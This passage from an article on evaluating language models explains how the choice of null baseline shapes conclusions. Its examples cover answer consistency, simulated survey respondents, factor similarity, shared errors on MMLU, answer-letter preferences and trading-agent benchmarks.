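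Six of the eight results come from the base models, which had to answer in a chat format they had not been trained for. The instruction-tuned models beat random choice in 13 of 15 combinations. The study is therefore much better evidence that a model can be responsive without being skilled than that this usually happens in the models people use.

The researcher also reports a correlation of 0.30 between the excess and the distance from random choice. The 21 points come from only seven models, and leaving out Qwen3-8B's three points changes the correlation to about −0.10, so neither value is strong evidence about models in general. The argument doesn't depend on the correlation, because one model that is clearly responsive and close to random is enough to show that the first test can't replace the second.

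The experiment is narrow in other ways. On its three other menus, the models' choices did not depend on the objects beyond the models' own preferences. When the models had to answer with a letter instead of the option's text, their choices did not depend on the objects in this way on any of the four menus, and in 11 of 32 combinations the model chose the same letter every time. The researcher has designed a version for people but has no results yet, so nobody knows whether people would choose the most informative option. A partner who reasons about why the player sent "egg" might also draw different conclusions from the literal partner in the formula. Even so, a simple program that picked the option whose wording was most similar to the objects, as measured by word embeddings, scored 0.640, higher than every model except Qwen3-8B.

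### What the random player leaves out

The null for the first test favours the same options as the model, while the random player in the second favours no option. A model's preferences can therefore raise or lower its informativeness score whether or not it understands the game.

This affects how to read the study's finding that five of the 21 combinations described the pair worse than random choice would. Random choice averages 0.399 on fit. One of the five scored 0.389, which is practically the same, but the other four scored between 0.179 and 0.239. A model could score that low by avoiding good descriptions, or by favouring an option that fits few objects, such as the aircraft carrier. Similarly, a model that always chose "football" would score well on many pairs without responding to any of them.

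Every size item has the same six options, so a permutation null would separate these explanations. It shuffles the model's choices across items, which preserves how often the model picks each option. If the model's actual score beat its shuffled scores, the model would have to be matching its choices to the objects in a useful way, even if it scored below the random player.

But a model's choices can depend consistently on the objects without being useful. For example, a model that chose a size by the number of letters in the objects' names would make the same choice in both orderings and easily pass the first test, but its scores would be no better than its shuffled ones. Rejecting "the model ignores the input" therefore doesn't show that the model's answers are good. Testing that requires a measure of how good each answer is, and a null distribution for that measure.

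### Consistency as evidence of ability

Psychologists distinguish reliability, whether repeated measurements agree, from validity, whether they measure the intended thing. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, applies this distinction to language models. Lin's example is a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time. Low reliability limits validity, because a measure's correlation with any outcome can't exceed the square root of its reliability. A reliability of 0.40, for example, limits the correlation to about 0.63. Inconsistent answers are therefore evidence against a strong ability, but consistent answers are much weaker evidence for one.

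Permutation consistency, which means choosing the same answer when the options change places, does go along with accuracy. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, moved the options through every position for 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. The share of questions on which the answer changed, called the flip rate, had a rank correlation of −0.95 with accuracy. Part of this is arithmetic. If a question has K options and the model sees it in K orderings, every change of answer produces at least one wrong answer, so

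flip rate ≤ K × (1 − accuracy).

A model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can therefore change its answer on at most 20% of them. An inaccurate model can still be perfectly consistent. The correlation also held where the limit had no effect, so the limit doesn't fully explain it.

To make a model more consistent, Ok and colleagues combined the probabilities from each ordering with those from its reverse. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every ordering rose by 6.2 points.

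Self-consistency, or giving the same answer each time a question is repeated, can be an even weaker guide. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants from a graduate course collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these cases, compared with 52% overall, so high agreement hardly reduced the risk of error. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. In a separate check, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer through two reshufflings on only 56% of 48 questions.

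Consistency was a better sign of correctness in tests of newer models on finance questions. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) reworded, translated or otherwise altered the questions they gave to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They counted 5.8% of the highly consistent answers as wrong, compared with 33.7% of the others. But about 90% of all answers were highly consistent, so they still accounted for 60% of the errors. In 77.7% of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant, so asking again would probably not have exposed the mistake.

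In larger models, a greater share of errors may be of this kind. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared different sizes of Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many, or slightly more, that stayed the same. A detector based on disagreement between samples did about as well as random guessing on the stable errors, and sometimes worse, because some correct answers varied more than the stable wrong ones.

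One remedy is to give credit only for answers that are both consistent and correct. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) does this for models that judge which of two responses is better, by requiring the right choice in both orders. The chance level then depends on how the judge guesses. A judge that always picks the first response scores 0%, and one that guesses at random, independently in each order, averages 25%. A judge that always prefers the response with more commas would average 50% if the number of commas were unrelated to quality. A score of 45% would therefore be far above chance for the random guesser but below chance for the judge that counts commas.

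## Simulated survey respondents and similarity scores against shuffled data

A question about whether an employee dislikes change at work has no correct answer, so a model that imitates survey respondents can only be judged by how closely its answers resemble those of real people. Companies and researchers are interested in these synthetic respondents because real surveys are slow and expensive. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 37 language models in this role and compared them with real employees and simple statistical programs.

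### The survey and the score

The human data come from 263 employees of Lithuanian businesses, who answered 68 questions online in March and April 2020. The survey combines four questionnaires, on attitudes to change (18 items), engagement with work (17), work performance (18) and engagement with changes at work (15).

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė selected 100 of these employees and gave each model their profiles, including age, gender, education, job level and sector, but none of their answers. The model then filled in the survey in Lithuanian as if it were each person. The score compares the resulting 100 sets of answers with those of all 263 employees. It runs from 0 to 1 and has five parts:

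- how often respondents choose each answer (25%)
- how strongly answers to different items correlate (25%)
- how consistent the answers are within the attitudes questionnaire (20%)
- how much of the link between attitudes and performance runs through engagement, known as the indirect effect (20%)
- how groups differ, such as managers and other staff (10%).

The real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.886 rather than 1, because any sample differs from the full group by chance. A perfect imitation of those employees would get the same score, so 0.886 is a human ceiling.

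The most important statistical baseline is a Gaussian copula, which measures how often each answer occurs and how answers to different items are correlated, then generates random respondents with the same properties. It uses only numerical data, without the wording of the questions.

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Copula fitted to all 263 employees | 0.936 |
| Real answers of the 100 employees | 0.886 |
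| Copula fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.824 |
| MiniMax-M3 (highest-scoring model) | 0.814 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (lowest-scoring model) | 0.586 |
| Each item drawn separately from the real answers | 0.444 |
| The middle of the scale for every item | 0.099 |

### How fair the comparison is

The first copula scored above the human ceiling because it was fitted to the data it was scored against. It also generated 263 respondents instead of 100, which reduces noise. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore fitted a second copula to the 163 employees whom the models did not imitate. It scored about the same as MiniMax-M3 and higher than the other 36 models.

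The second copula still has an advantage, since those 163 people make up 62% of the group that defines the score. It also requires their completed surveys, so a company with no survey data could not build it, while the models had only profiles. The result is therefore most relevant to researchers who already have some real answers and are considering a language model to generate more. Giving the models a few real answers didn't close the gap. When six of them saw the full answers of three employees, their average score went from 0.664 to 0.658.

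On the other hand, MiniMax-M3 is the best of 37 models, so luck probably contributed to its score. It matched the indirect effect almost exactly, scoring 0.998 on that part of the score. The 100 real employees scored 0.707 on the same part, because their indirect effect was about 0.15 away from the full group's value of 0.16. If real samples of this size can miss by that much, a nearly perfect match is weak evidence of skill. If MiniMax-M3 had also scored 0.707 on that part, its total would have been 0.756.

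The ranking also depends on the weights. When the indirect effect and the group differences each counted for 30%, MiniMax-M3 scored 0.796 and the second copula 0.704. The copula fitted to all 263 employees scored higher than every model under every weighting tried.

About 90% of the score doesn't depend on which person gave which answers. Randomly reassigning a model's 100 completed surveys to different people would change only the part for group differences. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model can predict how a particular person would answer. For the item "I don't like changes", Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared 31 models' answers with those of the 30 people they were imitating and found an average correlation of 0.05. In the models' answers, people who found the changes at work less relevant to them tended to dislike change more (an average correlation of −0.72), but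 this link was weak among the real employees (−0.14).

Synthetic respondents generated by language models were also easy to detect. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained classifiers to separate synthetic respondents from real ones and measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random synthetic respondent as more likely to be synthetic than a random real one. The median AUC for the language models was 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. The classifiers did no better than chance on respondents generated by the copula fitted to all the employees. One likely clue is that the models avoided the ends of the scale. The answers within a single survey had a standard deviation of 0.79 points for the models, compared with 1.19 for real employees.

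### Tucker's phi and the search for the best match

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė separately checked whether the models' answers grouped the items in the same way as human answers. They used factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many items by a few underlying factors. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. Tucker's phi measures the similarity between two factors from their lists of loadings, a and b:

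φ = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²).

It is 1 when the two lists are proportional. By convention, values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate a fair match, and 0.95 or more means the factors are practically identical.

Phi can be high even for unrelated factors. It doesn't subtract the average loading as an ordinary correlation does, so two lists of positive numbers get a positive phi in any order. Factors also have no fixed order, so the first factor in the model's data may correspond to the third in the human data. The program therefore searches for the pairing with the highest phi, which inflates the result, just as picking the best of 200 prompts does.

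A permutation null can account for both effects:

1. Shuffle the item labels in the model's table of loadings, so that each row belongs to a random item.
2. Search again for the best pairing of factors.
3. Calculate phi for each pair and take the average.
4. Repeat 500 times.
5. Calculate the p-value with the (g + 1)/(N + 1) formula.

The second step is essential. Without it, the observed phi would benefit from the search but the shuffled ones would not.

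For example, suppose a questionnaire has six items in two groups of three. In the human data, each item has a loading of 0.8 on its own group's factor and 0.4 on the other. The model's loadings are the same, except that one item from each group has the other group's loadings. The sum of squares for each factor is 3 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.16 = 2.4, and the sum of products is 2 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.32 + 2 × 0.16 = 2.24. Phi is therefore 2.24/2.4 = 0.93, close to the top of the "fair" range.

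There are 20 ways to choose which three items belong to the model's first factor, all equally likely after a shuffle.

| Items shared by the two first factors | Arrangements | Phi before pairing | Phi after pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The search raises the average from 0.90 to 0.94. Every arrangement then reaches at least 0.93, so the model's p-value is 1. Even a perfect phi would have a p-value of 10%, because six items are too few for a significant result. The high null values come mostly from the loadings of 0.4. If those were zero, the average after pairing would be only 0.70.

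The real questionnaires show the same effect. The last column leaves out models for which the factor analysis gave no valid solution.

| Questionnaire | Average phi | Average phi after shuffling | Models significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with work | 0.859 | 0.764 | 27 of 37 |
| Work performance | 0.828 | 0.365 | 30 of 30 |
| Engagement with changes | 0.802 | 0.708 | 20 of 35 |
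| Attitudes to change | 0.770 | 0.730 | 16 of 35 |

Engagement with work has the highest phi, but the evidence is much stronger for work performance. The model Nemotron 3 Super had a phi of 0.856 on engagement with work, which was not significantly higher than the values it got on shuffled data.

As in the small example, overlap between the factors is a more likely explanation for the high null values for engagement with work than the number of items and factors. In the human data, a single general factor accounts for 67% of the shared variation in attitudes to change but only 45% in work performance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the high values for engagement to its 17 items and three factors, but the performance questionnaire has 18 items and three factors, and its null average is less than half as high.

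### When shuffling removes too much

For this test, exchangeability means that, if the null hypothesis is true, any item could equally well have had any other item's loadings.

This is doubtful for work performance, because some of its items describe counterproductive behaviour and the rest describe good work. A model that could only tell good conduct from bad might put the counterproductive items in their own factor and easily beat the shuffled data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that the models preserved the structure of this questionnaire, but the test can't rule out this simpler explanation. A stricter null would shuffle only the items about good work. Other evidence suggests that the models blur distinctions. Across the four questionnaires, an average of 67% of subscale pairs in the models' data overlapped too much to count as distinct, compared with 33% in the human data.

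Shuffling can also make a chance pattern look significant. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) took a pattern of internal activity that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in one language and added it to a model reading another. This usually strengthened the model's preference for grammatical sentences. Rahbar then tested whether the benefit was smaller for languages with less similar grammar.

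The 17 languages gave 17 × 16 = 272 ordered pairs, and the correlation between benefit and distance was −0.22. Shuffling the 272 results individually gives a p-value of 0.0006. But each language appears in 32 pairs, so one unusual language affects 32 results. Shuffling individually scatters those results, which makes the null distribution too narrow. Rahbar instead shuffled the names of the languages, keeping each language's results together, and the p-value rose to 0.155. Even this null is imperfect because some languages, such as Hindi and Urdu, are closely related.

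### Similarity between networks, and between models and brains

Researchers also use similarity scores to compare the internal workings of neural networks. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that networks trained on different kinds of data represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the evidence for this was an effect of network size. Wider layers, which use more numbers to represent each input, raise some similarity scores even for unrelated networks. Researchers also often report only the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to compare, which can raise the best score by chance.

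To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which picture went with which caption. They applied the same shuffle to every layer and repeated the search for the best pair each time. Correcting each pair of layers separately before taking the best would still have left the result too high. They then calculated

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

where the threshold is roughly the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, and any negative result becomes zero. This resembles the chance-corrected score but is stricter, since its zero point is near the top of the null distribution instead of at the average.

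The correction reduced the correlation between similarity and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with linear CKA, which compares how two networks arrange a whole set of inputs. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level of this neighbour measure is only 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the networks are.

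Rahbar used the same CKA measure to compare language models with brain scans, and trained three small models to arrange 627 sentences the way they were arranged in the brain activity of people who had been shown them. The smallest model's similarity to the brain data rose from 0.095 to 0.337. The similarity between two halves of the human participants was about 0.54, so the model seemed to have reached 62% of this human ceiling.

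However, the smallest model also reached 0.31 when its training targets were scans shuffled among the sentences, or random noise of the same dimensions. Across the three model sizes, these substitutes produced 83% to 92% of the score reached with the real scans. The real scans added only 0.03 to 0.07, but this difference was significant at every size, so the models did learn something specific to the brain data. Training on the real scans also brought no detectable improvement on a grammar test.

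A researcher can anticipate part of this problem before training anything. Rahbar compressed the scans to 128 dimensions, and the shuffled scans had a similarity of 0.204 to the real ones, which is 128/627. With 256 dimensions, the similarity rose to 0.41. These values apply only to comparisons between two sets of scans. Language models can score lower, and the smallest one started at 0.095.

### Random responders and stronger baselines

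*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler null, a program that answers uniformly at random. It tested 50 models on 258 psychology experiments and compared the models' average responses with people's using R², the squared correlation.

| Type of experiment | Random responder | Best model | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
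| Video | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The random responder scores above zero because a squared correlation can't be negative. When two lists of n numbers are paired at random, the expected R² is 1/(n − 1), or about 0.07 for an experiment with 15 items. The human reference comes from comparing two halves of the participants, with an adjustment for the smaller groups. As a more direct check, Wu and colleagues repeated 15 experiments with new participants. The new averages had an R² of 0.84 with the original ones, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

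The best models are clearly better than the random responder, but its answers don't depend on the content of the experiments. Beating it doesn't show that a language model is needed, because a simple rule based on a few features of each item might also do well.

The Lithuanian survey allows a stronger comparison. The baseline that draws each item separately is almost the same as shuffling each item's answers among the employees, since it preserves how often each answer occurs but breaks the links between items. All 37 models beat this baseline's score of 0.444, but under the standard weights none beat either of the two copulas, which don't use a language model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend that researchers use a statistical baseline such as the copula, instead of a language model, to work out how many participants a study needs.

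## Shared errors among 24 models tested against several nulls

In the Lithuanian survey, the conclusion about the models depended on the baseline. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, went further, testing one set of benchmark results against six nulls to see whether models' errors share any structure that overall skill doesn't explain. If several questions need the same piece of knowledge, models that lack it should miss all of them. The data were the answers of 24 open models, such as Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-Small-22B, to 500 four-option questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

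### Eigenvalues of a table of right and wrong answers

Suppose eight models answer two law questions and two chemistry questions.

| Number of models | Law 1 | Law 2 | Chemistry 1 | Chemistry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | right | right | right | right |
| 1 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Every model gets both law questions right or both wrong, so their correlation is 1. The chemistry questions also have a correlation of 1, for the same reason. Results on a law question and a chemistry question match for six models and differ for two, so their correlation is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5.

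Each eigenvalue of such a table measures how much of the variation between models follows one pattern. The largest, λ1, corresponds here to the total score. It is the sum of one question's correlations with all four questions, including itself, so λ1 = 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3. The next pattern is the difference between a model's law and chemistry scores. For this pattern, the correlations between subjects count negatively, so λ2 = 1 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. The other two eigenvalues are zero. The four add up to the number of questions, as the eigenvalues of a correlation table always do.

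In a real benchmark, λ1 mostly reflects overall skill, and a second ability would raise λ2 or a later eigenvalue. But chance also raises the later eigenvalues, especially with hundreds of questions and only 24 models. Ali therefore needed to know how large the later eigenvalues would be if the models differed in only one skill.

### Six nulls with a single skill

All six nulls give each model one skill value, θ, and each question a difficulty, b. They differ in how skill turns into right answers. The simplest is the Rasch model:

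P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

The two-parameter model (2PL) multiplies θ − b by a slope, which describes how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a minimum success rate for guessing. A "letter-aware" null weights each model's guesses towards the answer letters it tends to pick. The table gives an example for a question of difficulty 0, a weak model of skill −1 and a strong model of skill 1.

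| Null | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 27% | 73% |
| 2PL, slope of 2 | 12% | 88% |
| 3PL, slope of 2, guessing rate of 25% | 34% | 91% |
| Letter-aware, weak model puts 90% of its guesses on A | 91% if the answer is A, about 15% otherwise | 91% (no favourite letter) |

The remaining two nulls are variants. KG-u includes guessing without letter preference, and the soft-preference null lets a model's favourite letter influence both its guesses and the answers it partly knows.

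Ali fitted each null to the real results, used it to simulate new results, and checked where the real λ1 fell among the simulated values.

| Null | Percentile of the observed λ1 |
|---|---|
| 3PL | 76.4 |
| Soft-preference | 85.7 |
| Letter-aware | 86.7 |
| KG-u | 98.7 |
| 2PL | 100 |
| Rasch | 100 |

The observed λ1 is the same in every row, but its one-sided p-value is about 0.24 against the 3PL null, about 0.013 against KG-u, and as low as the number of simulations allows against the two simplest nulls. A researcher who had tried only the Rasch null would have reported a highly significant result.

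Since λ1 mostly reflects overall skill, an extreme value would be evidence that the null poorly describes how one skill produces these answers, rather than evidence of a second skill. Ali called a null "adequate" if it reproduced λ1, and then looked for further structure in λ2, λ3 and λ4. The test compares the most unusual of these three with the most unusual of the three in each simulated dataset, which corrects for having three chances to find such structure.

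### Favourite answer letters

With the options in their original order, λ2 was above the 99th percentile of both the 3PL and the letter-aware nulls. To find out why, Ali rotated the options so that each one appeared once under each letter. The pattern behind λ2 followed the letters instead of the questions, and it depended on one model, Llama-3.2-1B. That model answered A to 81% of the questions, so it tended to get questions right when the answer was A and miss the rest.

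The answer key was nearly balanced, with 118 to 129 correct answers per letter, so the habit barely affected the model's expected score, but it still created correlations between questions.

An unbalanced answer key also distorts the score. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) gave models the options from Ukrainian judicial exam questions without the questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on 7,886 items, a z-score of 8.6 against a uniform guesser. But it answered A 92% of the time, and that preference alone would give a score of 28.7% on this key. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, and nearly all of its advantage over 25% remained after correcting for its letter preferences, so it was recognising correct options.

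Ovcharov's correction puts the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn and averages the model's accuracy across them. If a model's choice doesn't depend on what the options say, its accuracy with the answer at A is the probability that it picks A, and likewise for the other letters. Those four probabilities add up to 1, so the average is exactly 25% whichever letters the model favors.

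Models' letter preferences can also affect the answer key. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* found that Llama models tend to put the correct answer at A when they write multiple-choice questions, and that nearly all the models studied underuse D.

 In the same 2026 paper, the preference for the first position grew stronger when the models wrote their options without letters.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses a chi-square test to check whether models prefer certain answer letters. The null hypothesis is that a model chooses every letter equally often. This is sensible for a model that guesses, but an accurate model's choices follow the answer key, so an uneven key could lead to a rejection even if the model had no letter preference.

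### Counting false alarms on simulated data

The observed λ2 was too high even for the letter-aware null, which includes letter preferences. To see whether this pointed to a second skill, Ali simulated 200 datasets from the soft-preference null, in which the models have only one skill. λ2 exceeded the 99th percentile of the letter-aware null in 60% of these datasets and that of the 3PL null in 99.5%, compared with the roughly 1% expected if the null being tested were correct. Letter preferences that affect partly known answers are therefore enough to produce the rejection without a second skill.

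Against the soft-preference null, the three-eigenvalue test gave a p-value of 0.079. This result is inconclusive because the null failed a check that Ali had set in advance. For example, 21 of the 24 models got more questions right in all four rotations than the null predicted. The result also depends on whether the simulation includes replies with no readable answer, which counted as wrong. The observed λ2 was at the 95.1st percentile when the simulated data had the same gaps as the real data, and at the 99.8th when it had none.

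Ali then changed the scoring, counting a question as right only if a model answered it correctly in all four rotations. A model that always picks A gets nothing right, and a uniform guesser succeeds on one question in 256. This removed most of the credit for lucky guesses. The Rasch and 2PL nulls now reproduced λ1 and the 3PL null did not, the reverse of the earlier result. The test for further structure gave p-values of 0.026 with the 2PL null and 0.041 with the Rasch null.

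To check those p-values, Ali simulated 300 one-skill datasets from each of the two fitted models and counted how often the test falsely rejected at the 5% level. The table also shows the p-values recalibrated on the simulated data.

| Model that generated the data | False alarms, 2PL null | Recalibrated p, 2PL null | False alarms, Rasch null | Recalibrated p, Rasch null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 6.7% | 0.033 | 6.7% | 0.057 |
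| Rasch | 8.7% | 0.047 | 0.7% | 0.017 |

With 300 datasets, a rate of 6.7% is within the range expected from a true rate of 5%, but 8.7% is not. The recalibrated p-values fall on both sides of 0.05, so the evidence for further structure is marginal.

The rule for choosing a null did worse. It accepted the Rasch null when the data came from the 2PL model, and usually rejected it when the data came from the Rasch model. Reproducing λ1 is therefore weak evidence that a null is correct, which is a good reason to report results for both nulls.

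Near-duplicate models could also explain the marginal excess. It disappeared when Ali removed one model from each of two near-duplicate pairs, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. When two models from outside these pairs were removed instead, the excess stayed significant in 90% of cases with the 2PL null and 74% with the Rasch null. Near-duplicate models, like clustered items, provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Ali found this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation on other models.

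### Three ways to shuffle confidence judgments

Nulls made by shuffling can give results that differ just as sharply. A study published in May 2026 asked 20 leading models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks correctly, and compared their yes-or-no replies with their actual results. Its nulls are permutation nulls, although it describes them as bootstrapped.

One null shuffles each model's replies among the questions separately. This preserves how often each model answers yes, as the matched guesser did for the X-ray questions, but removes any agreement between models about which questions are easy. On factual benchmarks, the largest eigenvalue of the real replies was far above this null. The rejection shows that the models' replies agree on which questions look easy, but not that any model's replies reflect its own abilities.

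The other two nulls test something closer to self-knowledge. For two models, A and B, the study asked whether the more confident one on a question was also more likely to get it right. It measured this with Kendall's tau, calculated between the difference in confidence and the difference in results. The corresponding covariance has four parts:

cov(result A − result B, confidence A − confidence B) = cov(result A, confidence A) + cov(result B, confidence B) − cov(result A, confidence B) − cov(result B, confidence A).

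The first two parts measure how well each model's confidence predicts its own results, and the last two measure how well that confidence predicts the other model's results.

| What the null shuffles | What it preserves | What beating it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Both models' results and confidence, all separately | Each model's accuracy and how often it says yes | Differences in confidence carry some information about differences in results |
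| Each model's results and confidence together | Also how well each model's confidence predicts its own results | Differences in confidence carry more information than if the models found unrelated questions hard |

On SQuAD, a reading benchmark whose passages the study withheld at this stage, the average tau was 0.037. This was significantly above the null that shuffles everything separately and significantly below the null that keeps each model's results and confidence together. The models' confidence carried a little information about which of them would do better, but it mostly reflected difficulty they shared, which cancelled out in the comparison.

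Even the small positive tau vanished when the study compared only models with similar accuracy, so it came from stronger models being more confident overall. MathBench, a set of competition problems, was an exception, but there the reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could.

### When the null absorbs the effect

Adding features to a null rules out more explanations, but a null with enough features can account for any result. This problem arises in a dispute over whether language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models drawn from a set of 71. When both models in a pair got a four-option MMLU question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked at random among the three wrong options. Shared mistakes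 matter when one model grades another, because the grader marks them as correct.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) re-examined this finding with a null that includes question difficulty. Variation in difficulty alone can make independent models agree more often. If all questions are equally hard, two independent models that are each 70% accurate should both be right or both be wrong on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of questions. If each model instead gets 95% of the easier half right and 45% of the harder half, its accuracy is still 70%, but the expected agreement rises to 70.5%.

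Jo and colleagues fitted a model much like the 2PL null, treating every answer option as a separate item, and measured the remaining correlations. Most of the excess agreement shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative. One interpretation is that the language models make mistakes independently once difficulty is taken into account.

The other interpretation is that the null had treated the shared mistakes as question difficulty. The program estimates difficulty only from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 random forests, a simpler kind of prediction program, trained to predict people's incomes. Although the forests work alike, their mistakes seemed uncorrelated when the null used only their answers. The correlation appeared once they added other kinds of program that found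 different cases hard. OpenAI's language models showed the same effect.

In the extreme case, a null can give each model a success probability of 1 on every question it got right and 0 on every question it got wrong. Such a null reproduces the data perfectly and leaves no correlation to explain. Jo and colleagues proved that a null of this kind exists for any set of results. In practice, when they increased the number of separate skills in the null from 1 to 64, the leftover correlations shrank towards zero.

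They recommend deciding in advance which causes of agreement the null should account for, and then comparing several reasonable nulls. The choice depends on the question. Someone studying whether models copy one another's quirks may want to remove the effect of wrong options that all models tend to choose. For a job applicant whom every company's model rejects, the shared mistake is the harm, whatever caused it. Some agreement is also too strong to be plausibly explained by difficulty. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those.

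A tester can measure how much of an effect a null absorbs by planting one of known size in simulated data. Ali gave simulated models a second skill that affected only science and technology questions, refitted the nulls and repeated the test. When the second skill was as strong as the first, the test detected it in 91% of datasets with the 2PL null and 93% with the Rasch null. When it was half as strong, the figures were 20% and 21%. The typical λ2 was 28.2 with no second skill, 28.3 with the weaker one and 33.8 with the stronger one. The real λ2 was 29.0, so a second skill as strong as the first is unlikely, but the test could easily have missed one half as strong.

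## Trading agents compared with random stock choices

A trading agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to buy and sell. People often judge one by whether it made a profit or beat a stock index. These baselines leave out so much that an agent can beat them without skill, whereas a null with too many features can explain away a real effect. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) introduces rta-bench-1, a benchmark that compares agents with random choices from the same stocks on the same days.

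The benchmark replays three stretches of the US stock market: a rise from January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. An agent starts with $100,000 and can hold up to 10 of 56 large companies. After every fifth trading day it receives prices, indicators and headlines, and replies with a list of orders. The program fills the orders at the next day's opening prices and deducts costs. In "blind" runs, code names replace the companies' names. Wang tested six models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to mid-size commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of the 91 runs, one model traded one period.

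### Profit and the index as baselines

The index fund in the table is SPY, which tracks the S&P 500. The last column gives the lowest and highest of the six models' average returns in blind runs.

| Period | SPY | All 56 stocks, held equally | Trend-following rule | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 rise | +12.1% | +11.4% | +19.0% | −0.6% to +8.1% |
| 2022 fall | −18.6% | −12.4% | −5.9% | −8.4% to +1.4% |
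| 2020 crash and rebound | +17.2% | +40.1% | +67.4% | +0.9% to +25.4% |

In 2020, the 56 stocks returned an average of 40.1%, while the index fund returned 17.2%. The list consists of today's largest companies, so it favours those that did well after 2020, a problem known as survivorship bias. Someone who picked ten of the 56 at random and held them all year would have made 40.1% on average, beating the index by 23 percentage points with no knowledge of the companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned 25.4% that year, which was more than the index but far less than an equal investment in every stock on its list would have earned.

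The index was also a weak baseline in 2022, because an agent can lose less than a falling market by holding cash. All six models lost less than SPY, but on average they kept only 44% of their money in stocks. Holding cash lowers returns when the market rises. In a side experiment with nine stocks and index funds, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep half its money in cash, which raised its 2022 return by 24.3 points and lowered its 2020 return by 24.8 points.

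A profit alone is even weaker evidence. In *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), 21 models traded 15 US stocks and funds at live prices for 50 trading days in 2025, and all 21 made money. Because the agents traded the same few stocks on the same days, their profits are closer to one observation than to 21. Treating the profits as independent, each with a 50% chance, would wrongly put the probability of this result at about one in two million.

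### Swapping each stock for a random one

A random trader can also be a poor baseline if it trades very differently from the agent. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-nano on contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a team winning a match. The model lost $110.62, about 20 times as much as a random trader, which lost $5.13. But the model traded 2,077 contracts and the random trader only 83, so the model lost less per contract (5.3 cents, compared with 6.2 cents for the random trader).

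Wang's random trader copies the agent's activity and changes only the stocks. The test of single decisions works as follows:

1. For each purchase, take the stock's return over the next five trading days minus SPY's return. For each sale, reverse the sign, because the agent avoided that return.
2. Average these values over the run.
3. Replace the stock in every decision with a random other stock from the same sector, keeping the day and the direction (buy or sell), and recalculate the average.
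4. Repeat the third step 1,000 times.
5. Find the percentage of the 1,000 averages that are lower than the real one. This is the run's percentile rank.

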